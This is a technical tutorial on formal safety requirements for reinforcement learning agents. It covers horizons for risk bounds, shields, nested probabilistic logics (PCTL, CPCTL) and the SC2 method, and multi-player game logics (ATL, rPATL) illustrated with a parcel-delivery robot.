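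The risk usually varies from step to step. If pₜ is the risk at step t for a run that has been safe so far, the probability of staying safe is the product of the terms (1 − pₜ), and the risk of the run is at most the sum of the pₜ. Over an unlimited run, the total can stay small only if the risks shrink fast enough. Goodall and Belardinelli divide up a shield's risk budget ε using a sequence that meets this condition, 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²) for t = 0, 1, 2, …, which adds up to exactly ε. With ε = 0.01, the first step may carry a risk of about 0.006 and the tenth about 0.00006.

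An unbounded requirement therefore makes sense for tasks that end or that let the agent reach a state where it stays safe forever. The robot with two corners and a lobby is an example, since nothing more can happen to it once it has crossed the lobby.

### The case for a short horizon, and the case against

Jansen and colleagues give two arguments for short horizons. First, over an unlimited run, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, so it can't be used to tell good actions from bad ones. Second, errors in the model accumulate. If the modelled risk per step is 0.001 and the true risk is 0.002, the computed risk over 10 steps is 0.010 and the true risk is 0.020. Over 1,000 steps, they are 0.632 and 0.865.

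Goodall and Belardinelli give a general version of the second argument. To guarantee that a risk computed over H steps is off by at most ε′, they require each action's distribution over next states to be accurate to within ε′/H. Under their bound, the number of times the agent must have tried each action in each state grows with the square of H/ε′. Extending the horizon from 10 steps to 1,000 raises the bound by a factor of 10,000. The bound covers the worst case, so a particular task may need much less data.

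A short horizon can be inadequate because an agent can be safe for the next ten steps but already trapped. With reliable brakes, suppose the robot is six cells from the glass door at speed 3 and keeps its speed for one step. It is then three cells away. Even if it brakes from there on, it is one cell away after the second step and hits the door in the third. Keeping its speed therefore makes a collision certain, but a check has to cover three steps rather than two to detect this. Jansen and colleagues had the same problem in Pac-Man, where a shield with a ten-step horizon could not keep the player from being surrounded by three or four ghosts.

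The horizon must therefore be long enough to include the harm that follows from any irrecoverable state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that every such state leads to harm within some fixed number of steps, H*. Goodall and Belardinelli make a similar assumption for risks, giving the examples of a car that can no longer stop in time and a submarine that runs out of oxygen. H* is a few steps for the car but may be hundreds for the submarine. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest increasing the horizon until the agent reaches the desired level of safety. The assumption is plausible for the car and the submarine, because physics limits how long the harm can be delayed. It is harder to justify when the harm can come at any time, as when a player is cornered by ghosts that may take a while to close in.

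A designer can also keep the horizon short and require the agent to end up somewhere safe. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes sets of states in which an agent can stay safe indefinitely if it follows a suitable policy. The zero-risk states from the procedure for loops form such a set. If these states are labelled "refuge", the requirement is P≥0.99[¬unsafe U≤10 refuge], which means that the robot must have at least a 0.99 probability of reaching a refuge within ten steps without first entering an unsafe state. The robot at the glass door can reach a refuge by standing still. A submarine that can't surface within ten steps would fail this requirement even with plenty of oxygen, so it needs a longer horizon.

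### Formulas that go wrong

If a harmful state is not labelled unsafe, a policy can lead the robot into it to avoid the states that are. Suppose the modeller labels collisions as "unsafe" but forgets that the robot can fall down the stairs, which ends the run. After a fall the robot can no longer hit anyone, so the bottom of the stairs has a minimal risk of 0 in the model. The policy that maximises the probability of G ¬unsafe might then send the robot down the stairs to avoid a crowded lobby. The corrected requirement covers both harms: P≥0.99[G (¬hit ∧ ¬fallen)]. The modeller can catch such gaps by listing every state in which a run can end and deciding whether each is acceptable.

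Another mistake is to check for safety only at the moment of delivery, which matters when the model lets the robot leave an unsafe state and carry on. Under the formula P≥0.99[F≤30 (delivered ∧ ¬unsafe)], a run in which the robot knocks someone over, drives on and delivers in time counts as a success. The corrected formula, P≥0.99[¬unsafe U≤30 (delivered ∧ ¬unsafe)], requires the robot to avoid unsafe states up to and including the moment of delivery.

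If the robot can also re-enter the unsafe state, penalties no longer measure the probability that a run is unsafe. Suppose the robot hits someone with probability 0.01 and, after each collision, hits someone again with probability 0.5. The expected number of collisions is 0.01 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.02, twice the probability that a run contains at least one collision. If the modeller wants to measure that probability, the robot should be unable to leave the unsafe state, like q3 in the laboratory automaton.

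A robot can satisfy P≥0.99[G ¬unsafe] by standing still, so if there is no reward for doing the task, the formula has to include the task, for instance as P≥0.99[¬unsafe U≤300 delivered]. This formula ignores everything after the delivery, so a robot that hits someone on the way back can still satisfy it. To cover the return trip, the modeller can replace "delivered" with a label for being back at the depot after a delivery. The formula also treats lateness as a failure, just like a collision, so a robot that never hits anyone but arrives late 2% of the time violates it.

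## What can richer formulas say that a single avoidance probability cannot?

A requirement with a single probability treats all failures alike. It also can't express how many people the robot hits in a bad run, or how often it gets into situations it can escape only by luck. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *SC2*, distinguish four forms of safety requirement that differ in what they can express.

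| Form | Formula | Example for the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ C | it hits at most 0.1 people per run on average |
| One avoidance probability | P≥p[G ¬unsafe] | P≥0.97[G ¬hit] |
| Several avoidance probabilities | P≥p₁[G ¬l₁] ∧ … ∧ P≥pₖ[G ¬lₖ] | P≥0.97[G ¬hit] ∧ P≥0.95[G ¬blocking] |
| Nested PCTL | one P operator inside another | P≥0.9[G P≥0.6[G ¬hit]] |

### Expected cost

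In the formula for expected cost, cₜ is the cost at step t, E is the average over the runs the policy can produce, and γ discounts later costs just as it discounts later rewards. Suppose each person hit costs 1 and costs are not discounted (γ = 1). The robot can take a gallery, where it hits one person with probability 0.1, or a ramp, where its brakes fail with probability 0.01, in which case it hits ten people.

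| Route | Expected cost | Probability of hitting anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gallery | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ramp | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.01 |

A limit of C = 0.1 allows both routes, while P≥0.95[G ¬hit] allows only the ramp. If any collision would shut down the delivery service, the ramp is better because it is ten times less likely to cause one, and the expected cost doesn't show this difference. If the designer wants to limit the number of people hurt, the routes are equally bad, and the avoidance probability is misleading because it counts a run with ten victims the same as a run with one.

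A limit on expected cost gives some protection against collisions. Without discounting, every run in which the robot hits someone costs at least 1, so the probability of a collision can't exceed the expected cost. Discounting removes this bound. With γ = 0.9, a collision at t = 22 costs 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, so a robot that is certain to hit someone at that step stays within the limit of 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to hit someone at t = 230 also stays within the limit.

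The methods with an adjustable penalty enforce limits of this kind, though they may let the agent exceed the limit while it learns. According to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, these methods work on large problems and typically need no model.

### Several limits at once

Different harms may call for different limits. In the earlier delivery example, the robot hits someone with probability 0.05 in the main hall and 0.01 in the back corridor. Suppose the corridor also leads past a fire exit, which the robot blocks with probability 0.1, though never in a run with a collision. The robot has to take one of the two routes. The building's owner accepts a probability of 0.03 for collisions and 0.05 for blocking the exit:

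P≥0.97[G ¬hit] ∧ P≥0.95[G ¬blocking]

A single limit on the total, P≥0.92[G (¬hit ∧ ¬blocking)], would let the robot take the hall every time, with a 0.05 probability of hitting someone. The two separate limits rule this out, but the owner must then decide how to divide the total risk between the hazards.

Limits that the robot can meet separately may be impossible to meet together. If it takes the hall with probability x, it hits someone with probability 0.01 + 0.04x and blocks the exit with probability 0.1(1 − x). The collision limit requires x ≤ 0.5 and the blocking limit requires x ≥ 0.5, so the robot must take the hall with probability exactly 0.5. If the owner lowers the collision limit to 0.02, x must be at most 0.25, and no policy meets both limits. Separate queries don't reveal this conflict. Pmin=?[F hit] returns 0.01 and Pmin=?[F blocking] returns 0, but no single policy achieves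 both values.

An analyst therefore has to look for one policy that meets all the limits. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) cites earlier work that does this with a linear program. The task is harder when the agent must also learn to maximise a reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues knew of no earlier shield that strictly guarantees several avoidance limits during such learning.

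### Prospects along the way

Several avoidance limits still describe only how likely each harm is from the start of the run. They put no limit on how bad the robot's chances may become on the way. A nested formula can do this:

P≥q[G P≥0.6[G ¬unsafe]]

The inner part, P≥0.6[G ¬unsafe], is true in a state if the robot stays safe from there on with probability at least 0.6. The whole formula requires that, with probability at least q, the run visits only states where the inner part is true.

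Suppose the robot sets off and finds the lobby empty with probability 0.7, in which case it stays safe forever. With probability 0.3 it ends up in a crowd, where it avoids hitting anyone with probability 0.5.

| State | Prospect of staying safe | Probability of never being in a low-prospect state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 |
| Empty lobby | 1 | 1 |
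| Crowd | 0.5 | 0 |

From the start, P≥0.8[G ¬unsafe] is true but P≥0.8[G P≥0.6[G ¬unsafe]] is false. Half of the runs that enter the crowd end without a collision, but they still count as violations under the nested formula. The result depends on the inner threshold. If it were 0.5, the crowd would be acceptable and the probability that a run satisfies the nested requirement would rise from 0.70 to 0.85. If it were above 0.85, the start state itself would fail the inner requirement and that probability would be 0.

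No combination of unnested probabilities could replace this formula. Suppose that in a second building the robot always passes a closed door, and with probability 0.15 someone steps out too late for it to stop. If "unsafe" is the only label and any collision happens on the second step in both buildings, then both produce the same sequences of labels with the same probabilities. Every PCTL formula without nesting therefore has the same truth value in both. But in the second building the robot's chance of avoiding a collision stays at 0.85 until the door opens, so the nested probability is 0.85 instead of 0.70. Ohlmann and colleagues state a general theorem that some nested formulas have no equivalent without nesting.

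Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest reading a low-prospect state as one where a human might need to take over. The nested probability is then the probability that the robot never needs help, which differs from the probability that it stays safe with help. If an operator could take over in the crowd and prevent every collision, the risk in the first building would fall from 0.15 to 0, but the risk in the second would stay at 0.15 because there is no warning. The nested probability is still higher for the second building, because a warning counts against safety as much as a collision does.

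A nested formula can favour a policy that causes more harm. In an example from Ohlmann and colleagues, an agent has two options, and the formula is P≥7/12[G P≥7/12[G ¬unsafe]].

| Option | Probability of staying safe | Probability of never being in a low-prospect state |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time safe for good, half the time in a state with prospect 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| A single step that ends safely with probability 2/3 and in harm otherwise | 2/3 | 2/3 |

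The safer option violates the formula, while the more dangerous one satisfies it. The same conflict appeared in their experiment with a robot on a slippery grid that had unsafe outer edges and a dividing wall. The strategy with the highest nested probability used the right-hand corridor. It had a higher average risk of reaching an unsafe edge than a strategy that used the left-hand corridor, but it was less likely to enter a high-risk state.

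A designer can require both by adding P≥0.7[G ¬unsafe] to the formula with 7/12. Neither option alone then meets both limits, but an agent that picks the safer option with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5 does.

Nesting adds less when the plain formula already sets a strict limit. Once the robot enters a state with a prospect below 0.6, its probability of causing harm is above 0.4. If the total probability of harm is at most 0.01, the probability of ever entering such a state is therefore at most 0.01/0.4 = 0.025. So P≥0.99[G ¬unsafe] already guarantees P≥0.975[G P≥0.6[G ¬unsafe]]. Conversely, a nested formula guarantees the plain one with the same outer threshold q, because an unsafe state has a prospect of 0.

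### One policy for the whole formula

What is likely to happen from a state depends on what the agent does next, so it matters which policy each P operator refers to. Ohlmann and colleagues evaluate every operator under the single policy the agent follows. Model checking often evaluates each operator separately, which can give a different answer.

In the model with two corners and a lobby, take the formula P≥0.9[G P≥0.85[G ¬unsafe]]. A robot that is careful at both corners satisfies it, with a prospect of 0.9 in every state before the end of the lobby. If the inner operator had to hold under every policy, the formula would be false at the start, where the riskiest policy has a prospect of only 0.729. If the inner operator had to hold under just one policy, the test would be too lenient. A robot that plans to take the risk at the second corner has a prospect of only 0.81 there, but it would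 pass because it could have been careful.

### The continuing fragment

Finding a policy for an arbitrary PCTL formula is very hard. For PCTL with step limits such as U≤30, Ohlmann and colleagues cite proofs that no algorithm can always decide whether a suitable policy exists, if policies may use memory and randomness. Without step limits, the question is open. They therefore define a smaller logic, continuing PCTL (CPCTL), which still allows nesting. Its grammar is:

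Φ ::= a | ¬a | Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ | P≥q[φ]

φ ::= Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂)

Here a can be a label, "true", or "false". The operator W, "weak until", is like U, except that a run also satisfies Φ₁ W Φ₂ if Φ₁ holds forever. In CPCTL, Φ₁ must still hold at the moment Φ₂ comes true. Choosing "false" for Φ₂ gives G Φ₁, so CPCTL includes single avoidance limits, several limits joined by "and", and the nested formulas above.

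To find a policy, the algorithm gives the agent a memory that holds a target for every probability in the formula. In the crowd example, the initial targets might be 0.85 for staying safe and 0.70 for never having a low prospect. At each step, the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and new targets for each state that might come next. An inner formula such as P≥0.6[G ¬unsafe] counts as true only where its target is at least 0.6. A target also may not exceed the weighted average of the targets for the next states, unless the run has already fulfilled the path formula. The numbers in the crowd example pass these checks. With weights 0.7 and 0.3, the average of 1 and 0.5 is 0.85, and the average of 1 and 0 is 0.70. A target of 0.75 for never having a low prospect would fail. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that if every step passes these checks, the policy achieves all its targets.

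Every CPCTL formula with thresholds above 0 implies a simple condition on labels, and any policy that is certain to maintain this condition forever satisfies the whole formula. For P≥q[G P≥0.6[G ¬unsafe]], the condition is ¬unsafe. The word "continuing" in the name reflects a similar property, that the agent can put off satisfying the formula as long as it maintains the condition in the meantime. The algorithm therefore starts with the states where the robot can avoid all risk and works backwards, as in value iteration. The features that CPCTL leaves out would break one of these steps.

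| Left out | Example that CPCTL can't express | Why it causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| U (until) | P≥0.9[¬hit U delivered] | The agent could put off the delivery forever and still pass the check at every step |
| X (next) | P≥0.9[X delivered] | It implies nothing about the labels of the current state |
| "or" between state formulas | P≥0.9[G ¬lab] ∨ P≥0.9[G ¬lobby] | A robot that keeps moving between lab and lobby always satisfies "not in the lab or not in the lobby", but satisfies neither half of the formula |

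These omissions matter little when the requirement is only about safety. The grammar excludes P≤0.01[F unsafe] but includes the equivalent P≥0.99[G ¬unsafe], and a counter in the state can replace a deadline. The reward has to encode the requirement to deliver.

Any policy the algorithm returns satisfies the formula. Ohlmann and colleagues also prove that it finds one whenever some policy would still satisfy the formula with every threshold set slightly higher. The fair coin toss between the hall and the corridor falls outside this guarantee because it meets both thresholds exactly. The algorithm, as published, stops only when it finds a policy, so while it is still running, a designer can't tell whether the formula is impossible to satisfy or the algorithm just needs more time.

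### Training an agent under a nested formula

The *SC2* study adds a reward to this method. Its shield stores the targets in the state, which generalises earlier shields that store a single risk allowance. A neural network, trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, proposes probabilities for the actions and targets for the next states. If the proposal fails the checks, the shield blends it with one that is known to pass until the mixture also passes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the formula throughout training, and that the best policy under the shield achieves as much reward as the best policy that satisfies the formula. The second result concerns the best policy the shield permits, so PPO may still learn one that achieves less reward.

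They tested the formula P≥q[G P≥0.6[G ¬unsafe]] with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 in four environments.

| Environment | Reward | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, the buffer task described earlier | −1 whenever the buffer is empty | choosing fast transmission in more than half the steps |
| Colour bomb, a 15 × 15 grid where moves can go astray | +1 for reaching a yellow, blue or pink region | bombs |
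| Mini-Pacman, 8 × 10 | +1 per coin | one ghost |
| Pacman, 15 × 19 | +1 per coin | one ghost |

In the streaming task, the reward conflicts with the safety limit. Packets leave the buffer at a rate of 0.7 per step and arrive at a rate of 0.9 with fast transmission and 0.1 with slow. For arrivals to match departures, the agent would have to transmit fast three quarters of the time, which the limit rules out.

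The results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, or five for Pacman. The study plots the reward per episode during training, with one curve for each q, but its text gives no reward values and does not describe how the curves differ. In principle, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 can't increase the best achievable reward, because every policy that meets the stricter requirement also meets the looser one. The text does not state how much the stricter requirement reduces reward. It also reports no measured rate of violations, so the claim that the agents were safe during training rests on the proofs.

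Both requirements are loose for a robot among people. With q = 0.9, the agent may reach an unsafe state with probability up to 0.1. With q = 0.5, the limit is 0.4 rather than 0.5, because the starting state must have a prospect of at least 0.6.

The proofs assume that the shield has the correct transition probabilities, which it rarely does in practice, according to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The implementation of *SC2* also handles only discrete environments. The largest, Pacman, has more than 100,000 states even when the model leaves out the coins, and the experiments ran on a laptop processor. That is a large number of states for a method that computes sets of achievable targets for each one, but very small compared with an Atari game.

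Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not compare their method with others in the main text. They knew of no other method that maximises reward under general CPCTL formulas with guarantees during training. But CPCTL also covers plain avoidance, for which other shields exist, and a comparison on an avoidance formula could have shown whether the extra generality slows learning or lowers the reward.

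## How does ATL say who cooperates and who may oppose the agent?

In every model so far, the robot made all the choices and chance determined everything else. Suppose the robot now has to cross a road between two buildings while a van approaches. The van's driver also makes choices, and an MDP has no good way to represent them. The modeller can treat the driver's behaviour as random, for instance by assuming that the driver brakes with probability 0.9, but the result is then only as good as that guess. Alternatively, the MDP's policy can make the driver's choices as well as the robot's. Pmax=?[G ¬unsafe] then returns the probability of staying safe if both choose as safely as they can, and Pmin=?[G ¬unsafe] returns it if both choose as dangerously as they can. Neither query covers a careful robot that meets an unpredictable driver.

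Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) separates cooperating players from possible opponents by naming the players who cooperate. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, designed it for open systems, whose behaviour depends on their environment as well as their own state. They ask whether such a system can make choices that guarantee a property whatever choices the environment makes.

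### Players, moves and strategies

The model behind ATL is a game structure. It has a set of players, a set of states with labels, and a set of moves for each player in each state. In every round each player picks a move, and the moves together determine the next state. There is no chance yet. A game is turn-based if only one player has a real choice in each state. The junction is such a game, and on a dry road it looks like this:

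| State | Who chooses | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrival | robot | go | entered |
| arrival | robot | wait | waiting |
| entered | driver | brake | across |
| entered | driver | drive on | collision (unsafe) |
| waiting | driver | pass slowly | across |
| waiting | driver | pass fast | across |

If the robot waits, the van passes first and the robot then crosses an empty road. The van's speed matters only when the road is icy.

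A strategy gives a player's next move for every possible history. Once some players have fixed their strategies, the others can still steer the game along different runs, which are called the outcomes. ATL has the following formulas:

Φ ::= a | ¬Φ | Φ₁ ∨ Φ₂ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X Φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G Φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(Φ₁ U Φ₂)

Here a is a label and A is a set of players, called a coalition. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ¬unsafe is true in a state if the players in A have a joint strategy, made up of one strategy for each player, under which no outcome from that state ever reaches an unsafe state, whatever the other players do.

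A model checker finds the states where this is true by using the procedure for finding zero-risk states in an MDP, with the other players taking the place of chance. It removes the unsafe states, then repeatedly removes any state from which A cannot force the next state to be one of those remaining. For the coalition ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩, it removes "entered" because the driver may drive on, and keeps "arrival" because the robot can wait. Alur and colleagues show that the time to check an ATL formula grows only in proportion to the number of transitions in the game and the length of the formula.

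### From "all paths" to "some path"

The answer depends on who is inside the brackets:

| Formula | In "arrival" | In "entered" |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩G ¬unsafe | false | false |
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ¬unsafe | true | false |
| ⟨⟨driver⟩⟩G ¬unsafe | true | true |
| ⟨⟨robot, driver⟩⟩G ¬unsafe | true | true |

In the first row the coalition is empty and nobody commits to anything, so the formula is true only if every possible run is safe. This is the "all paths" requirement of CTL, the logic from which PCTL developed. The formula is false here because the run in which the robot goes and the driver drives on is unsafe. In the last row the coalition contains every player. Together they determine the whole run, so the formula is true if at least one safe run exists, which is CTL's "some path" requirement. A game with a single player has only these two coalitions, so ATL and CTL coincide. With more players,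 ATL also covers coalitions that contain some of the players but not all.

Adding a player to a coalition never reduces what the coalition can enforce, since its strategy already had to work whatever the newcomer did. But a guarantee for the larger coalition is weaker, because it also depends on the newcomer's cooperation. Anyone who relies on ⟨⟨robot, driver⟩⟩G ¬unsafe has to make sure that the driver follows the joint strategy.

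Players outside the coalition need not be hostile. Whether ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ¬unsafe is true in "arrival" doesn't depend on whether the driver is helpful, distracted or in a hurry. For the same reason, the formula being false in "entered" doesn't mean a collision will happen. Most drivers would brake, but the robot can no longer ensure that they do.

Alur and colleagues give the example of a train that must ask a controller for permission to enter a railway crossing. CTL can express that some run exists in which the train stays out, but not who can bring that run about. ATL can express that the controller is able to keep out a train that has no permission, whatever the train does, and that the controller can't force the train in. The example also distinguishes safety from progress. The train alone can't guarantee that it will ever enter, because the controller may keep refusing, but the two together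 can. Similarly, if the driver could also stop at the junction and stay there, the parcel robot could still avoid a collision by waiting, but it couldn't guarantee a safe crossing on its own.

### Who commits first

The definition of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ puts "there is a strategy for A" before "for every behaviour of the others", so the coalition A needs a single strategy that works against all of those behaviours. Having a different strategy for each behaviour isn't enough.

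Suppose the robot and the van meet head-on in a narrow alley. At the same moment, each swerves to its own left or its own right. They pass safely if both choose left or both choose right. Otherwise, they end up on the same side of the alley and collide.

| | Driver swerves left | Driver swerves right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot swerves left | safe | collision |
| Robot swerves right | collision | safe |

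The robot has a safe move for each of the driver's two moves, but no single move is safe against both, so ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ¬unsafe is false. In the definition by Alur and colleagues, the coalition commits to its moves in each round before the other side does.

The driver can't enforce a collision either, because each of the driver's moves is safe if the robot happens to match it. So "the robot can't enforce safety" means only that every robot strategy fails against some driver strategy, not that a single driver strategy defeats them all. Alur and colleagues use a game with this structure to make the same point. In every state of a turn-based game, by contrast, either the coalition can enforce its objective or the remaining players can enforce the opposite. In the state "entered", for example, the robot can't enforce safety and the driver can enforce a collision.

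In the alley, ⟨⟨robot, driver⟩⟩G ¬unsafe is true because "both left" and "both right" are safe plans. The two collide if the robot follows the first plan and the driver follows the second. When the formula is true, a safe joint plan exists, but the players still have to agree on one, which is a problem for agents that learn separately.

### Adding chance

If the road at the junction is icy, a van may skid into the robot even while braking, and a passing van may clip the robot while it waits at the kerb.

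| State | Driver's action | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| entered | brake | 0.01 |
| entered | drive on | 0.5 |
| waiting | pass slowly | 0.02 |
| waiting | pass fast | 0.04 |

Plain ATL can include the ice only as another player. If the ice is outside the coalition, ⟨⟨robot, driver⟩⟩G ¬unsafe is false because some possible run ends in a skid whatever the robot and driver do, even if the risk is one in a million. If the ice is inside the coalition, the formula is true as long as the robot could stay safe by luck.

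*Probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards*, or rPATL, adds the missing numbers. Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, combine the coalitions of ATL with the P operator of PCTL. Their safety formulas have the form

⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥p[G ¬unsafe]

This means the players in C have a joint strategy under which the probability of never reaching an unsafe state is at least p, whatever strategies the others use. The model is a turn-based stochastic game. Each state belongs to one player, who picks an action, and that action sets the probability of each possible next state. An MDP is the special case with one player.

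The brackets also show whether a requirement on an MDP must hold under every policy or under at least one. In the model with two corners and a lobby, ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩P≥0.8[G ¬unsafe] is false at the start because it covers every policy, while ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩P≥0.8[G ¬unsafe] is true there because it needs only one policy that meets the threshold.

The R in rPATL stands for rewards, which can also represent costs. A formula can require that a coalition be able to keep an expected cost within a limit, whatever all the other players do. In an example from *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020), one robot must be able to reach its goal with at most 1.5 expected crashes, however a second robot behaves. Expected cost has the same drawbacks here as with a single agent.

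### Computing what a coalition can guarantee

The query ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Pmax=?[G ¬unsafe] returns the highest probability of staying safe that C can guarantee. Let v(s) be this probability in state s. It is 0 in an unsafe state. Elsewhere, the equation resembles the one for the minimal risk, except that it takes the highest average if a member of C moves there and the lowest if someone else does:

v(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · v(s′) if a player in C chooses in s

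v(s) = minₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · v(s′) otherwise

For the coalition ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ at the icy junction, we can work backwards from the end:

| State | Who chooses | Values of the actions | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| entered | driver | brake 0.99, drive on 0.5 | 0.5 (lowest) |
| waiting | driver | pass slowly 0.98, pass fast 0.96 | 0.96 (lowest) |
| arrival | robot | go 0.5, wait 0.96 | 0.96 (highest) |

The robot should wait, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.96 that it never reaches an unsafe state. So in "arrival", ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩P≥0.95[G ¬unsafe] is true and ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩P≥0.97[G ¬unsafe] is false. Waiting is the right strategy only for this coalition, because going would be slightly safer if the driver were certain to brake.

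If the game has loops, these equations can have several solutions, of which the largest is correct. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the formula as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≤1−p[F unsafe], where the coalition minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state and the other players maximise it. Value iteration then works as it did for the minimal risk in an MDP, with the same kind of numerical error.

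The calculation reduces any number of players to two, one who makes all the choices for the players in C and one who makes all the choices for the rest. If three drivers outside the coalition approach the junction, the result allows for the worst combination of their actions, including combinations they would have to plan together. This makes the guarantee strong, but the probability it gives may be much lower than what the robot would achieve among drivers who act independently.

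Which players are in a coalition can matter more than how many there are. In an example from Chen and colleagues, players 1 and 3 can together reach a target from the starting state with probability at least 0.5. Players 1 and 2 can't guarantee any chance of reaching it, because player 3 controls the last step and can refuse to take it.

Games are harder to solve than MDPs. The minimal risk in an MDP can be computed in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based stochastic games. In practice, value iteration can handle fairly large models. Chen and colleagues built their method into PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM. For a team-formation model with five players and 907,993 states, PRISM-games took about 11 seconds to compute the highest probability of reaching a goal. A reward query on an electricity-network model with seven households and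 6.2 million states took almost 18 minutes.

### An example with three robots

Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, in *PRISM-games*, use a model in which three robots take turns to move around a grid of six locations, one of which is a hazard. Obstacles can deflect a robot or hold it where it is. One of their queries asks how safe the first robot can keep itself:

⟨⟨robot1⟩⟩Pmax=?[G ¬hazard1]

The answer follows from the listed movement probabilities. From its starting location, the robot can go east or south. Going east leads to the hazard with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot in place to choose again. Going south leads to the hazard with probability 0.1, and to two other locations with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1. From either of these, the robot can avoid the hazard forever. So the robot should go south, which gives a value of 0.9. The other robots can interfere only by occupying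 one corner of the grid. This strategy never needs that corner, so including them in the coalition would not raise the value.

Coalitions can also be nested. Another of their formulas is

⟨⟨robot1⟩⟩P<0.01[F ¬⟨⟨robot3⟩⟩P≥0.95[G ¬hazard3]]

The formula is true if the first robot can make it very unlikely that the third robot ever reaches a state where it no longer has a strategy that avoids the hazard with probability at least 0.95. The inner coalition chooses its strategy afresh in each state, and that strategy only has to exist. The third robot might be following a different one. This lenient reading of nested formulas, which Ohlmann and colleagues avoid, suits a requirement about what a player is able to do, but not one about what the player will do.

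### Moves at the same time

In a turn-based model, each player sees the previous player's move. That is reasonable at the junction, where the driver can see the robot enter the road, but not in the alley. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues extended rPATL and PRISM-games to concurrent games, where players can choose at the same time. Choosing at random can help in these games. Suppose the robot swerves left with probability x. It passes safely with probability x if the driver swerves left, and with probability 1 − x if the driver swerves right. The robot can guarantee only the smaller of these, which is largest at x = 1/2, so tossing a fair coin guarantees safe passage with probability 1/2.

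| Model of the alley | Highest probability of safety the robot can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Robot swerves first and the driver sees it | 0 |
| Both swerve at once, no random choices | 0 |
| Both swerve at once, random choices allowed | 1/2 |
| Driver swerves first and the robot sees it | 1 |

The physical alley is the same in every row, so a modeller whose software handles only turn-based games has to choose carefully who moves first. If the players really move at once, the figure will be correct or too low when the outsiders respond to the coalition's move, but it can be far too high when the coalition responds to theirs.

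To solve concurrent games, PRISM-games treats each state as a small table like the one for the alley. In each round of value iteration, it uses a linear program to find the best random choice for every state. The approach of Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues relies on a theorem that the highest probability the coalition can guarantee equals the lowest to which the others can limit it. In the alley both are 1/2, since a driver who tosses a coin also limits the robot to 1/2. Random choices thus remove a gap in plain ATL, where a coalition may be unable to enforce an outcome that the others are also unable to prevent.

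At the icy junction, for example, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩P≥0.97[G ¬unsafe] is false because a driver who always passes fast and never brakes keeps the probability of safety at or below 0.96, whatever the robot does. This strategy guarantees a risk of at least 0.04, which is more than the 0.03 the requirement allows but far from certain harm.

*On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010) illustrates one more complication of concurrent games with an example in which no strategy lets a player reach a goal with probability 1, although the best value is the limit of what the player's strategies achieve. This can happen in a version of the junction. In each round, the robot goes or waits while the driver drives or stays. If both move, they collide. If only one moves, the robot gets across, either at once or after the van has gone. If neither moves, they try again. If the robot goes with probability 0.001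 in each round, the standoff is certain to end, and the probability of a collision is at most 0.001. Smaller probabilities bring the risk as close to 0 as the designer likes. But a robot that accepts no risk can never go first, and if the driver stays forever, it never crosses. The query ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩Pmax=?[¬unsafe U across] therefore has the value 1, while ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩P≥1[¬unsafe U across] is false.

### What the players see and remember

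ATL and rPATL, as defined so far, assume that every player knows the full state of the game. Suppose the driver in the alley swerves first, but fog hides the van. The robot moves second but can't tell which side matches, so the probability it can guarantee falls from 1 to 1/2, just as if both had moved at the same time.

Alur and colleagues also define a version of ATL in which each player's strategy may depend only on the labels that player can observe. They require every member of a coalition to be able to observe the labels its task refers to, because a player can't aim for something it can't detect. This restriction makes checking formulas much harder. If every coalition in a formula has just one member, checking can take exponential time. If players who observe different labels have to cooperate, no algorithm can decide every case, even for turn-based games without chance.

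Software for shields usually makes the stronger assumption that the players have full information. For example, *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) computes shields for these games from rPATL queries such as ⟨⟨shield⟩⟩Pmax=?[G≤14 ¬crash]. If the real robot can't see around a corner, the probability of avoiding a crash computed for the full-information game may be higher than the robot can achieve. The error comes from what the robot is assumed to know, because hiding information from the driver as well wouldn't lower the robot's guarantee.

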